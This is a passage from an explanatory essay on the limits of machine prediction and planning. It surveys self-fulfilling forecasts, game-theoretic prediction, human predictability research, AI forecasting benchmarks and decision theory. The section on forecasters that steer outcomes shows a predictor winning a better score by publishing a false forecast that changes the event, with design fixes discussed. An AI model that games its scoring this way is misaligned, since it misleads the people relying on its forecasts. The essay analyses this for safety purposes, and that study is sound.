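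Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that a machine can't, in general, work out how far ahead its own forecasts are reliable. The paper describes an agent with a system for reasoning, a predictor of limited precision and an incomplete model of itself. The agent's greatest prediction horizon is the longest time for which its forecasts stay within a fixed error, whatever the starting point. To verify a horizon, the agent would have to prove a statement about every possible starting point and about its own predictor. Ganguly links this to Turing's result on programs that run for ever, described earlier, and to Gödel's proof that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

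The paper adds little to those results. Ganguly claims no new theorem about incompleteness or chaos and only sketches the proof, and one step of the sketch looks doubtful. The problem resembles Turing's in that no finite run can confirm that a forecast will never fail. But forecasts of a chaotic system do eventually fail, so a machine that knows the rules can find out when by comparing its forecast with a more precise calculation until the two disagree. Guinn measured the horizon of a simple chaotic rule this way. Even a correct proof would show only that no single method works for every environment. Meteorologists know roughly how far ahead their forecasts are useful because they have checked thousands of them against the weather. A machine could do the same, but its record would be a poor guide in new circumstances, including many the machine itself would create.

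### Can a published forecast come true?

Counterpredictive devices suggest that no forecaster could publish a correct prediction of how people will behave. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe the infinite regress that led many to this view. If the forecaster publishes a new forecast that allows for people's reaction to the first, people react to the new one too, so it also needs correcting, and so on.

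Two papers from 1954 showed that the regress can end: *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and a paper on election polls by Herbert Simon. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a share p of a town will vote for a new bridge. Some voters like to be on the winning side, so the actual share is 0.3 + 0.5p.

| Published forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|
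| 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 0.525 | 0.5625 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |

A forecast of 0.6 comes true because it is a fixed point, meaning that it solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p. The newspaper can find it privately by starting with any guess for p, calculating 0.3 + 0.5p, and using the result as the next guess. Each repetition halves the error.

A fixed point exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes behaviour jump. A forecast of 0 is either right or too low, and a forecast of 1 is either right or too high. If both are wrong, some forecast between them must be exactly right, because the error can't change from too low to too high without passing through zero. Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

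If the reaction to a forecast jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose 80% of a town goes to the beach when the forecast turnout is below 50%, because people expect plenty of room, and only 20% goes when the forecast is 50% or more. Turnout is then always 80% or 20%, but a forecast of 80% produces 20% and a forecast of 20% produces 80%, so no forecast is right. The box with two lights is the extreme case, like a town with one resident who always does the opposite of what is forecast.

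Real crowds usually react more smoothly than this, because some people give up on the beach at a forecast of 0.4 and others at 0.6. A finite crowd still reacts in steps of one person, which matters little in a city but a lot in a committee of three. So published forecasts are safest when many people decide separately, and riskiest when a president or a general decides alone.

A forecaster may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know exactly how people react, including how far they believe the forecast. If only half of those swayed by the newspaper believed it, the actual share would be 0.3 + 0.25p, and the correct forecast would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. If the newspaper still published 0.6, the actual share would be 0.45,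 and the bridge would lose despite the forecast of a win.

Later economists disagreed about how often a correct forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that there is at least one in most cases where a public forecast would otherwise defeat itself. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, there may be no correct forecast unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. Jordan's result is a problem for the premise because the machine is supposed to draw on as much data as possible.

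### When forecasting becomes steering

Some reactions have more than one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and customers in a bank run are trackers. If a trusted forecaster says that hardly anyone will withdraw money, hardly anyone does, but if it says that nearly everyone will, nearly everyone does. Both forecasts would be correct, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy, and its choice decides whether the bank survives.

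A predictor with several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from helps determine the future by choosing one. Ismael gives a pure example, in which someone asks an oracle, "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Any answer is true, so the oracle can pick the one whose effects it prefers. Ismael thinks human decisions work in much the same way. A person who decides to go for a walk makes a prediction that helps bring about the walk, and doesn't need to work out beforehand what they will decide.

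A forecaster may steer even when there is only one fixed point, if its reward depends on its accuracy. Suppose the probability of an event is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is now the probability that the forecaster announces. The penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The honest forecast of 0.6 has an average penalty of

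0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If the forecaster announces that the event is certain, the event's true probability rises to 0.8. The forecaster is then badly wrong one time in five, but its average squared-error penalty is only 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. It gets its best score by giving a false forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares two ways of designing such a forecaster. The first chooses the forecast that maximises its score, accounting for how the forecast changes the event, as in the example. The second treats the event's probability as given while it chooses a forecast, so it can settle only where the two agree, here at 0.6. If there are several such points, the starting values and the search procedure determine which one it reaches. The post describes the second design as safer because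 the AI doesn't choose the point to suit its own aims. The second design makes a more honest adviser, but the machine in the premise has to be closer to the first because its purpose is to choose.

### Can equals predict each other?

Unlike the people and simple devices discussed so far, a rival of equal ability can predict the predictor in return. The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players simultaneously choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the first player learns to predict the second, the second starts losing and has good reason to change strategy, which would make the prediction wrong.

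*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know one another's exact payoffs can't learn to predict one another, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. In matching pennies, the standard solution is for both players to choose heads or tails at random, with equal odds. But a rational player has a reason to choose at random only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same. Foster and Young add a tiny random amount to each payoff, which gives exact equality a probability of zero. Each player then always prefers one side, however slightly, so its choice is no longer random. A rival who learned to predict that choice would exploit it. The players therefore either never learn to predict each other or fail to act on what they have learned.

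The main reply comes from research on ideal agents of the same family as Hutter's AIXI. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each starts by giving some probability to the strategy the other is using. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because the best strategy against a set of possible opponents is usually more complicated than any opponent in the set. When two players both choose strategies this way, neither one's set tends to include the other's strategy.

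Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a large set of strategies without this defect. Every player can consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that reports whether a given program will output 1 with more than a given probability. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output. Suppose a program, like the box with two lights, asks the oracle which of its two possible outputs is likelier and then produces the other one. The oracle answers at random, with equal odds, so the program outputs 1 half the time and 0 half the time. Neither output is likelier, so neither answer is false. Random answers fill in the kind of jump that left the beach forecast without a fixed point.

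With such an oracle, players can learn to predict one another and end up close to an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) corrected and completed the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They also explain that Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because their set of strategies can be listed one by one, which rules out adding arbitrary amounts to the payoffs, and because the oracle can make heads and tails worth exactly the same. They use the same method to build an agent that is uncertain about its own future choices and holds consistent beliefs about them.

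The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions, and neither describes real machines very well. A program cannot compute a reflective oracle. It can only produce guesses that approach the right answers, with no way to determine how close they are. All the players must also share the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues struggle to justify this assumption, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Rivals built by competing companies may have little reason to share one.

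Even when the reply works, it gives each player less than the premise requires. A player who has learned to predict a perfect opponent at matching pennies knows that the next coin has a one-half probability of being heads. This forecast is correct but doesn't help the player win.

### What if there are several superintelligences?

Wolpert's second theorem concerns two devices, Bob and Alice, that people can set up independently, so that no question put to one limits what they can ask the other. Suppose Bob is asked, "Is Alice's answer yes?" and Alice is asked, "Is Bob's answer no?" If Bob correctly says yes, Alice has also said yes, which makes her wrong. If Bob correctly says no, Alice has also said no, and is again wrong. However intelligent they are, they can't both be certain of answering correctly. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer the answers of all the others. In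 *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves a related result, that no universe can contain more than one device of a more powerful kind, the counterpart of a computer that can run any program.

So two superintelligences can't both predict each other with certainty, as the strictest form of the premise requires. They can come much closer by predicting probabilities, but how close depends on whether their interests conflict. Two machines that only need to avoid a collision both gain by being predictable, like drivers who keep to the same side of the road. They could publish their plans or let each other inspect their programs. Foster and Young's players can do neither, because they learn only from observed actions. But inspection leads to a regress of its own if each machine tries to simulate the other simulating it, so one of them has to stop first and commit to a choice.

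Machines in conflict gain by being unpredictable, and the best of them would probably randomise deliberately. Overall results may still be easy to predict. Over a million rounds of matching pennies between perfect players, each will almost certainly win between 49.8% and 50.2%, although nobody can predict any single round. This helps little when one move decides the conflict. If a rival chooses at random which of two sites to attack, a machine that can defend only one has even odds of picking the right one, the same as a person tossing a coin.

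## How predictable are people, and how well does AI forecast now?

Unlike players in matching pennies, most people don't spend their day trying to outguess a forecaster, so how well a machine could predict them is more a question of evidence than of logic. The answer also depends on what the machine is trying to predict. A life insurer can predict quite accurately how many of its customers will die next year, but not which ones. Researchers have tested forecasts of a person's next act, the course of a person's life and the course of a society.

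### What will one person do next?

The most direct way to predict someone would be to copy their brain into a computer and run the copy ahead of the original. Not knowing enough about how brains work may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations a second, and even the highest is far below the limit for Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop. But biologists have had a map of the connections between all 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and by 2023 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm.

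Chaos would limit even a very good copy. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence. The standard equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre can produce steady, regular or chaotic firing, and experiments have found signs of chaos in single neurons of sea slugs and lobsters. Small networks can be chaotic too. In one group of connected guinea pig neurons, small differences doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

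Two experiments on the senses show how easily nerve cells move in and out of chaos. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, and above twelve, only every fourth. Above fifteen, it is chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell fires chaotically until the animal meets a smell it has learned, and then the firing becomes regular.

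The evidence for whole brains is less clear. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos or just noise during normal brain activity. The recordings do show chaos during epileptic seizures, when small differences double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

AI Impacts infers that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second, though that figure is rough. An initial error of one part in a million has to double 20 times to reach full size, which takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig rate and six to ten seconds at the seizure rate. The difference hardly matters for a planner, which needs to predict much further than ten seconds ahead.

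A copy of a person can differ from the original in every detail and still do the same things. Two simulations of the atmosphere soon produce different storms, yet both have warmer summers than winters. Similarly, a copied commuter whose neurons all fire at different moments from the original's may still catch the same train. This happens wherever the chaos averages out over many cells. Some neurons that are chaotic on their own become regular in a network, and others are always regular. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) gives the example of the 40,000 or so neurons that control the heart, which can keep a transplanted heart beating for a decade or more. Nobody knows how much of human behaviour depends on chaos in the brain. Close decisions are the most likely to depend on it, because a small push can change the outcome.

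Most attempts to predict people are based on their past behaviour, which is often very regular, rather than on their brains. In 2010 Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues studied three months of location records from 50,000 mobile phone users. They calculated from the repetition in these records that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical user's whereabouts about 93% of the time. Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are, especially at night, and the calculation doesn't explain why someone departs from routine.

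Psychologists have tested AI on choices that are harder to predict. In *Centaur* (2024), Marcel Binz and colleagues took Llama 3.1, a general language model, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of participants left out of the training better than existing psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task, and on some entirely new kinds of task.

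Centaur predicts people's choices better than the existing models, but it still makes plenty of errors. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2025, it gave the choices people actually made a probability of about 64% on average, compared with 57% for the specialised psychological models (both are geometric averages). It was also predicting only one choice ahead, using the person's real earlier choices. On the other hand, psychologists design these tasks so that people will choose differently from one another, which leaves out highly predictable behaviour such as putting on shoes before leaving the house.

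The seven-point gap between 57% and 64% came from a fault in the older models, not from randomness in people, and researchers can now track that fault down. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers have used Centaur as a benchmark, refining a simple, readable model of a task until it predicts almost as well. Forecasting with Centaur doesn't require it to resemble the human mind internally. Whether it does is disputed, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) discusses how to interpret its success.

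Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular people in a study now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and habits, as that person would. The simulations got about 69% of the answers right, while the participants repeated about 81% of their own answers two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) summarises the result by saying the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own.

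A predictor can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose someone is slightly unsure about a question and has an 80% chance of saying "yes" each time they are asked. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a machine that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. So the simulations had more room for improvement than the ratio suggests, although answering a questionnaire is very different from deciding to leave a job or a marriage.

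### How will a life turn out?

The best-known test of predicting lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers released 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine, along with outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The task was to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the carer had taken job training. Researchers from many fields took part, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

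The organisers scored the forecasts by R², the share of the squared error that a forecast removes compared with guessing the average for everyone. A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller (√0.8 ≈ 0.89), and 0.05 means it is 2.5% smaller.

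The winning entries, many of them built with machine learning, were also only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs: the mother's education, race and marital status, and a measure of how the family was doing when the child was nine. The teams tended to be wrong about the same families. If their methods had been at fault, different methods should have failed on different families, so the shared failures suggest that something was missing from the data.

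To find out what was missing, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divided a forecaster's error into two parts. Learning error arises because the algorithm hasn't found the best rule for turning the data into a forecast, and data on more families or a better algorithm would reduce it. Irreducible error remains even with the best possible rule, because families that look identical in the data go on to live different lives. Some of the reasons were things the survey hadn't asked about or had measured badly, and others were events after the last survey and before the child turned 15. They concluded that we should expect many predictions of this kind to fail even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

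This error is "irreducible" only with the same data. A new survey question can make some of it predictable, and a machine with access to a family's messages and bank account would have much information that the survey missed, though not about a car crash four years away.

Much larger datasets have improved some predictions. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024) used health and work records covering Denmark's population of about six million. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and was right about 78% of the time on a test group in which half had died.

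Outside such a test group, deaths at these ages are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people will die, and the model correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It then flags 78 people who die and 2,178 who don't, so only about one in 29 flagged people dies. That is about three and a half times the average risk, which is useful to an insurer but a poor basis for predicting whether a particular person will die.

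### How will a society change?

Errors about individuals partly cancel out in large groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how groups of Europeans answer surveys. The model got the direction of the differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions left out of its training, about 4.5% of the answers would have to change for its prediction to match the real distribution. Using the national figure instead gave 5.6%, so most of the accuracy came from people in a country being fairly alike. Predicting opinions that people already hold is also easier than predicting a war or a recession.

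The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls the famous finding of Tetlock's 2005 book that the experts did little better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. Tetlock then helped run the winning team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. The questions were mostly about events between a month and a year away. A small group of volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, forecast consistently well, and they have been the standard for AI forecasting ever since.

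The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of the squared gap, described earlier, between forecast and outcome. A lower score is better. The table shows how five forecasters would score on ten elections if the favourite won eight of them.

| Forecast for the favourite | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| 60% every time | (8 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.20 |
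| 80% every time | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 | 0.16 |
| 100% in five races it correctly sees as safe, 60% in the rest | (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.12 |
| Certain and right every time | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster can lower the score from 0.20 to 0.16 just by judging better how often favourites win, so that difference is learning error. Lowering it from 0.16 to 0.12 requires information, such as local polls, to distinguish safe races from close ones. Some of the remaining 0.12 may depend on things nobody could find out before the vote, but we can't tell how much from the score.

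Scores from a few questions also depend heavily on luck. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters with a betting market on 16 American Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101, assuming the Democrat won Alaska, where counting was unfinished. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. That one race could therefore change the superforecasters' score by 0.022, which is more than the 0.015 gap between them and the market if the Democrat won.

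### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, has far more questions. Software generates the "dataset" questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts, for example whether a figure will be higher on a given date. The rest, called "market" questions, come from prediction platforms and are more often about one-off events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire. The AI answers every question before the outcome is known, so it can't have seen the results in training.

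The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, perfect forecasts give 100, and the forecaster in the table who always says 80% gets 60. Harford reports that in October 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Language models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

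AI quickly caught up with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best Brier score by a language model improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The institute expected parity around November 2026. In July, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which depend less on looking up data.

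Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts used in the comparison date from 2024. The people and the models answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. It admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. Early rankings can also mislead. Good Judgment pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list in March 2026, but only one still did by April.

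The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This means that the bot team typically gave what actually happened a probability about a quarter of one percent lower than the professionals did. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten.

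| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individual forecasters were still human. In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on the same platform, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting firm, reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) and adds that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Together, the results put the best AI systems about level with the best people on questions about the next few weeks or months. There is no comparable record for forecasts ten years ahead, because nobody has had time to build one.

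The premise also needs a slightly different kind of forecast from these, because a planner has to know what would happen under each plan open to it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025, the systems did much worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think AI has improved since then but is still behind the top superforecasters.

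Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If the central bank cuts interest rates sharply next spring, unemployment will probably rise, because central banks make such cuts when they expect a recession. But the cut itself wouldn't necessarily cause job losses. To isolate the effect of the one factor it controls, an AI could change only that factor and forecast the outcome under every combination of the other relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. One company already tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The institute plans to test the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

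Human and AI forecasters have both been poor at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the top forecasters of both kinds saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, that year. AI solved one within months. One miss at 5% proves little, but the forecasts have been too low year after year. Popper's argument was about advances like this.

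### How much of the error is permanent?

AI and superforecasters have almost the same score, but that is weak evidence of a limit on forecasting accuracy, because an AI that was overtaking people would also match their score at some point. If the scores stay near 69 for several years while AI improves at other things, that will be better evidence.

A forecaster's record shows only that error can be reduced at least that far. The best index so far, 68.9, corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10, so the unavoidable error on questions like these is probably no higher than that and could be much lower. De Neufville lists several ordinary faults that still make AI forecasts worse, such as web pages the systems cannot read, overconfidence and mistakes with probability. AI systems also work mostly from public information. A machine that could read a government's emails would have an informational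 advantage over every superforecaster, unrelated to its intelligence.

A forecasting score depends as much on the questions as on the forecasters. Tournament organisers choose questions whose answers are in doubt and leave out those with obvious answers, such as whether France will still have a railway next month. A score of 69 therefore doesn't mean that the world is only 69% predictable.

Some of the remaining error must be permanent, at least at longer range. Whether a particular driver skids on ice next January depends on weather that nobody can now foresee, and the skid can kill someone's parent or a country's prime minister. Researchers have no way to measure how much of history depends on events like this, because they would need to run the same history many times.

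Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment with pop songs in 2006. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. The experimenters randomly assigned many of the visitors to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads. The best songs, as judged by visitors who couldn't see any download counts, seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another.

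No amount of intelligence could have picked that winner from the songs and the kind of people who visited, because these were the same in every world. A machine that also had data on each visitor's taste and order of arrival might have done much better. A machine given the first few hundred downloads could probably have identified the winner, even if it had made no prediction at the start.

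## Can calculation settle which future to choose?

A machine that had calculated the exact probability of each outcome under every plan would still have to choose a plan. According to decision theory, the study of such choices, this requires a set of options, a set of possible states of the world, a ranking of the outcomes, and a rule for choosing when the true state is unknown.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a cook who is wondering whether to crack another egg into an omelette. If the egg is fresh, the omelette will be large, and if it is rotten, the omelette will be ruined. Leaving the egg out gives a small omelette either way. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how desirable it is, and the expected utility of an action a is the average over the possible states s,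 weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s).

Suppose the large omelette has a utility of 10, the small one 6 and the ruined one 0, and the egg has a 90% chance of being fresh. Cracking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is more than the 6 from leaving it out. But if the cook values the small omelette at 9.5, leaving the egg out is better. The outcomes rank the same in both cases, so the machine needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

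### When the data do not exist

The formula also needs probabilities, and sometimes no amount of computing can supply them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss what economists call identification problems, which are gaps in knowledge that more data of the same kind do not shrink. In one example, an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. If we assume nothing about the rest, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A poll ten times larger with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. To get a single figure, pollsters have to assume that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do.

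The same thing happens in medicine. Suppose a doctor knows that treatment A works for 50% of patients. In a trial of treatment B, half the patients dropped out, and B worked for 60% of those who stayed. If B failed for everyone who dropped out, its success rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If it worked for all of them, the rate is 80%. The width of this range, 50 percentage points, is the share of patients whose results are missing.

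Two well-known rules for choosing don't need probabilities. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available.

| Choice | If B's true rate is 30% | If B's true rate is 80% | Worst success rate | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, regret 0.2 less than B's, i.e. 0 | 50%, regret 0.3 | 50% | 0.3 |
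| B | 30%, regret 0.2 | 80%, regret 0 | 30% | 0.2 |

The doctor would choose A under maximin and B under minimax regret. To use expected utility instead, the doctor has to guess B's success rate among the patients who dropped out. If that rate is m, B's overall rate is 0.3 + 0.5m, so B is better if the doctor expects m to be above 40%. A doctor who assumes that the dropouts did as well as the others expects 60% and chooses B. One who suspects that many left because B wasn't helping may guess 20% and choose A. More computing power would not change the arithmetic or the table.

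Dominitz and Manski note that researchers agree on one step, discarding any option if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. There is rarely a rule for choosing among the remaining options that is best whatever the true state is.

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI avoids the disagreement by starting with fixed probabilities that favour simple explanations. Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague, and say they know of no serious reason to think simple worlds are more likely than complex ones. The choice of starting probabilities can matter, despite the common defence that evidence eventually corrects them. Evidence can correct the probabilities for tomorrow's weather, but more results from the patients who stayed in a study cannot correct a guess about those who left.

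Knowledge can narrow the range, though. If the doctor could justify assuming that B's success rate among the dropouts was between 45% and 75%, its overall rate would be between 52.5% and 67.5%, and all three rules would pick B. But the more an assumption narrows the range, the harder it is to justify. A machine that knew more about the disease, and about why people leave trials, might be able to justify an assumption that a doctor could not.

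Dominitz and Manski doubt that current kinds of AI will handle missing data better than people do, because published machine-learning methods mostly assume that missing cases resemble similar observed ones. That is a fair criticism of the methods, but Dominitz and Manski didn't test whether an AI agent could investigate the missing cases and work out a sensible range. They also accept that a future AI might decide better by some method nobody can now imagine. Their argument that computing cannot replace missing data is much stronger than their argument that machines will handle the gaps no better than people.

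### Can the machine go and get the data?

A superintelligence could often collect the missing data by telephoning the patients who dropped out, checking hospital records or running a new trial. But even in a perfect trial, nobody can observe how a patient on treatment B would have done on treatment A. Researchers can still estimate the average difference between the treatments by assigning them at random, which makes the two groups alike apart from chance, provided that patients take the assigned treatment and stay in the trial. The results may still not apply to a different population.

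A doctor with many patients can also hedge by giving 60% of them B and 40% A. The average regret is then at most 0.12 whichever treatment is better (0.6 × 0.2 or 0.4 × 0.3). If the doctor follows up all the patients, their results show what to give the next ones.

A choice about the whole world may be impossible to test against its alternative. Dominitz and Manski point out that there is only one climate history to learn from, so several climate models can fit it reasonably well and still predict different amounts of future warming. Suppose a machine is considering whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere for a century. It can test the particles on a small scale, but it can't run the century twice, once with the spraying and once without. A simulation can't replace that comparison, because it only works out what its assumptions imply.

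### States that nobody has thought of

The range for treatment B at least contains the true answer, but a planner may also face states that are missing from its list. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to create modern expected utility theory, thought it should apply only in a "small world". Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called using it anywhere else "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted. People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large world they have to cross some bridges when they come to them.

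Even a superintelligence cannot store a fully detailed and accurate model of the world, because it is part of that world and therefore smaller than it, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. This means that none of its hypotheses about the world is exactly true. Standard Bayesian learning, which shifts probability between hypotheses as evidence arrives, loses many of its guarantees in that case.

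Suppose a coin is fair, but a machine considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 90% of the time or that it lands heads 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. If the difference is exactly 100, the machine gives odds of about 10^95 to one in favour of a false hypothesis.

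About half the tosses were heads, which fits neither hypothesis, so a sensible machine would add a third. This works because the tosses continue. It helps much less with a new kind of weapon or a new form of government, where the first surprise may come after the decision. The machine could assign a 5% probability to "something else", but it couldn't calculate how each plan would turn out in that case.

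Demski and Garrabrant describe a stranger difficulty with the options themselves. To compare options, a machine has to work out what would happen if it took each one, including those it will not take. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10. It first searches for a proof that $5 is the better choice, and takes $10 if it finds none. Surprisingly, with enough time to search, it takes the $5:

1. Consider the statement "taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields nothing".
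2. If the program found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5.
3. The statement would then be true. Its second half would hold because, in logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, and the program would not be taking the $10.
4. So the program can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By a result called Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable.
5. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

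Practical AI systems don't choose by searching for proofs about themselves, so this is more a gap in the theory of choice than a fault to expect in a product. But it shows that a planner can reason without error from a complete description of its situation and still choose badly.

### Would an advanced AI rank futures at all?

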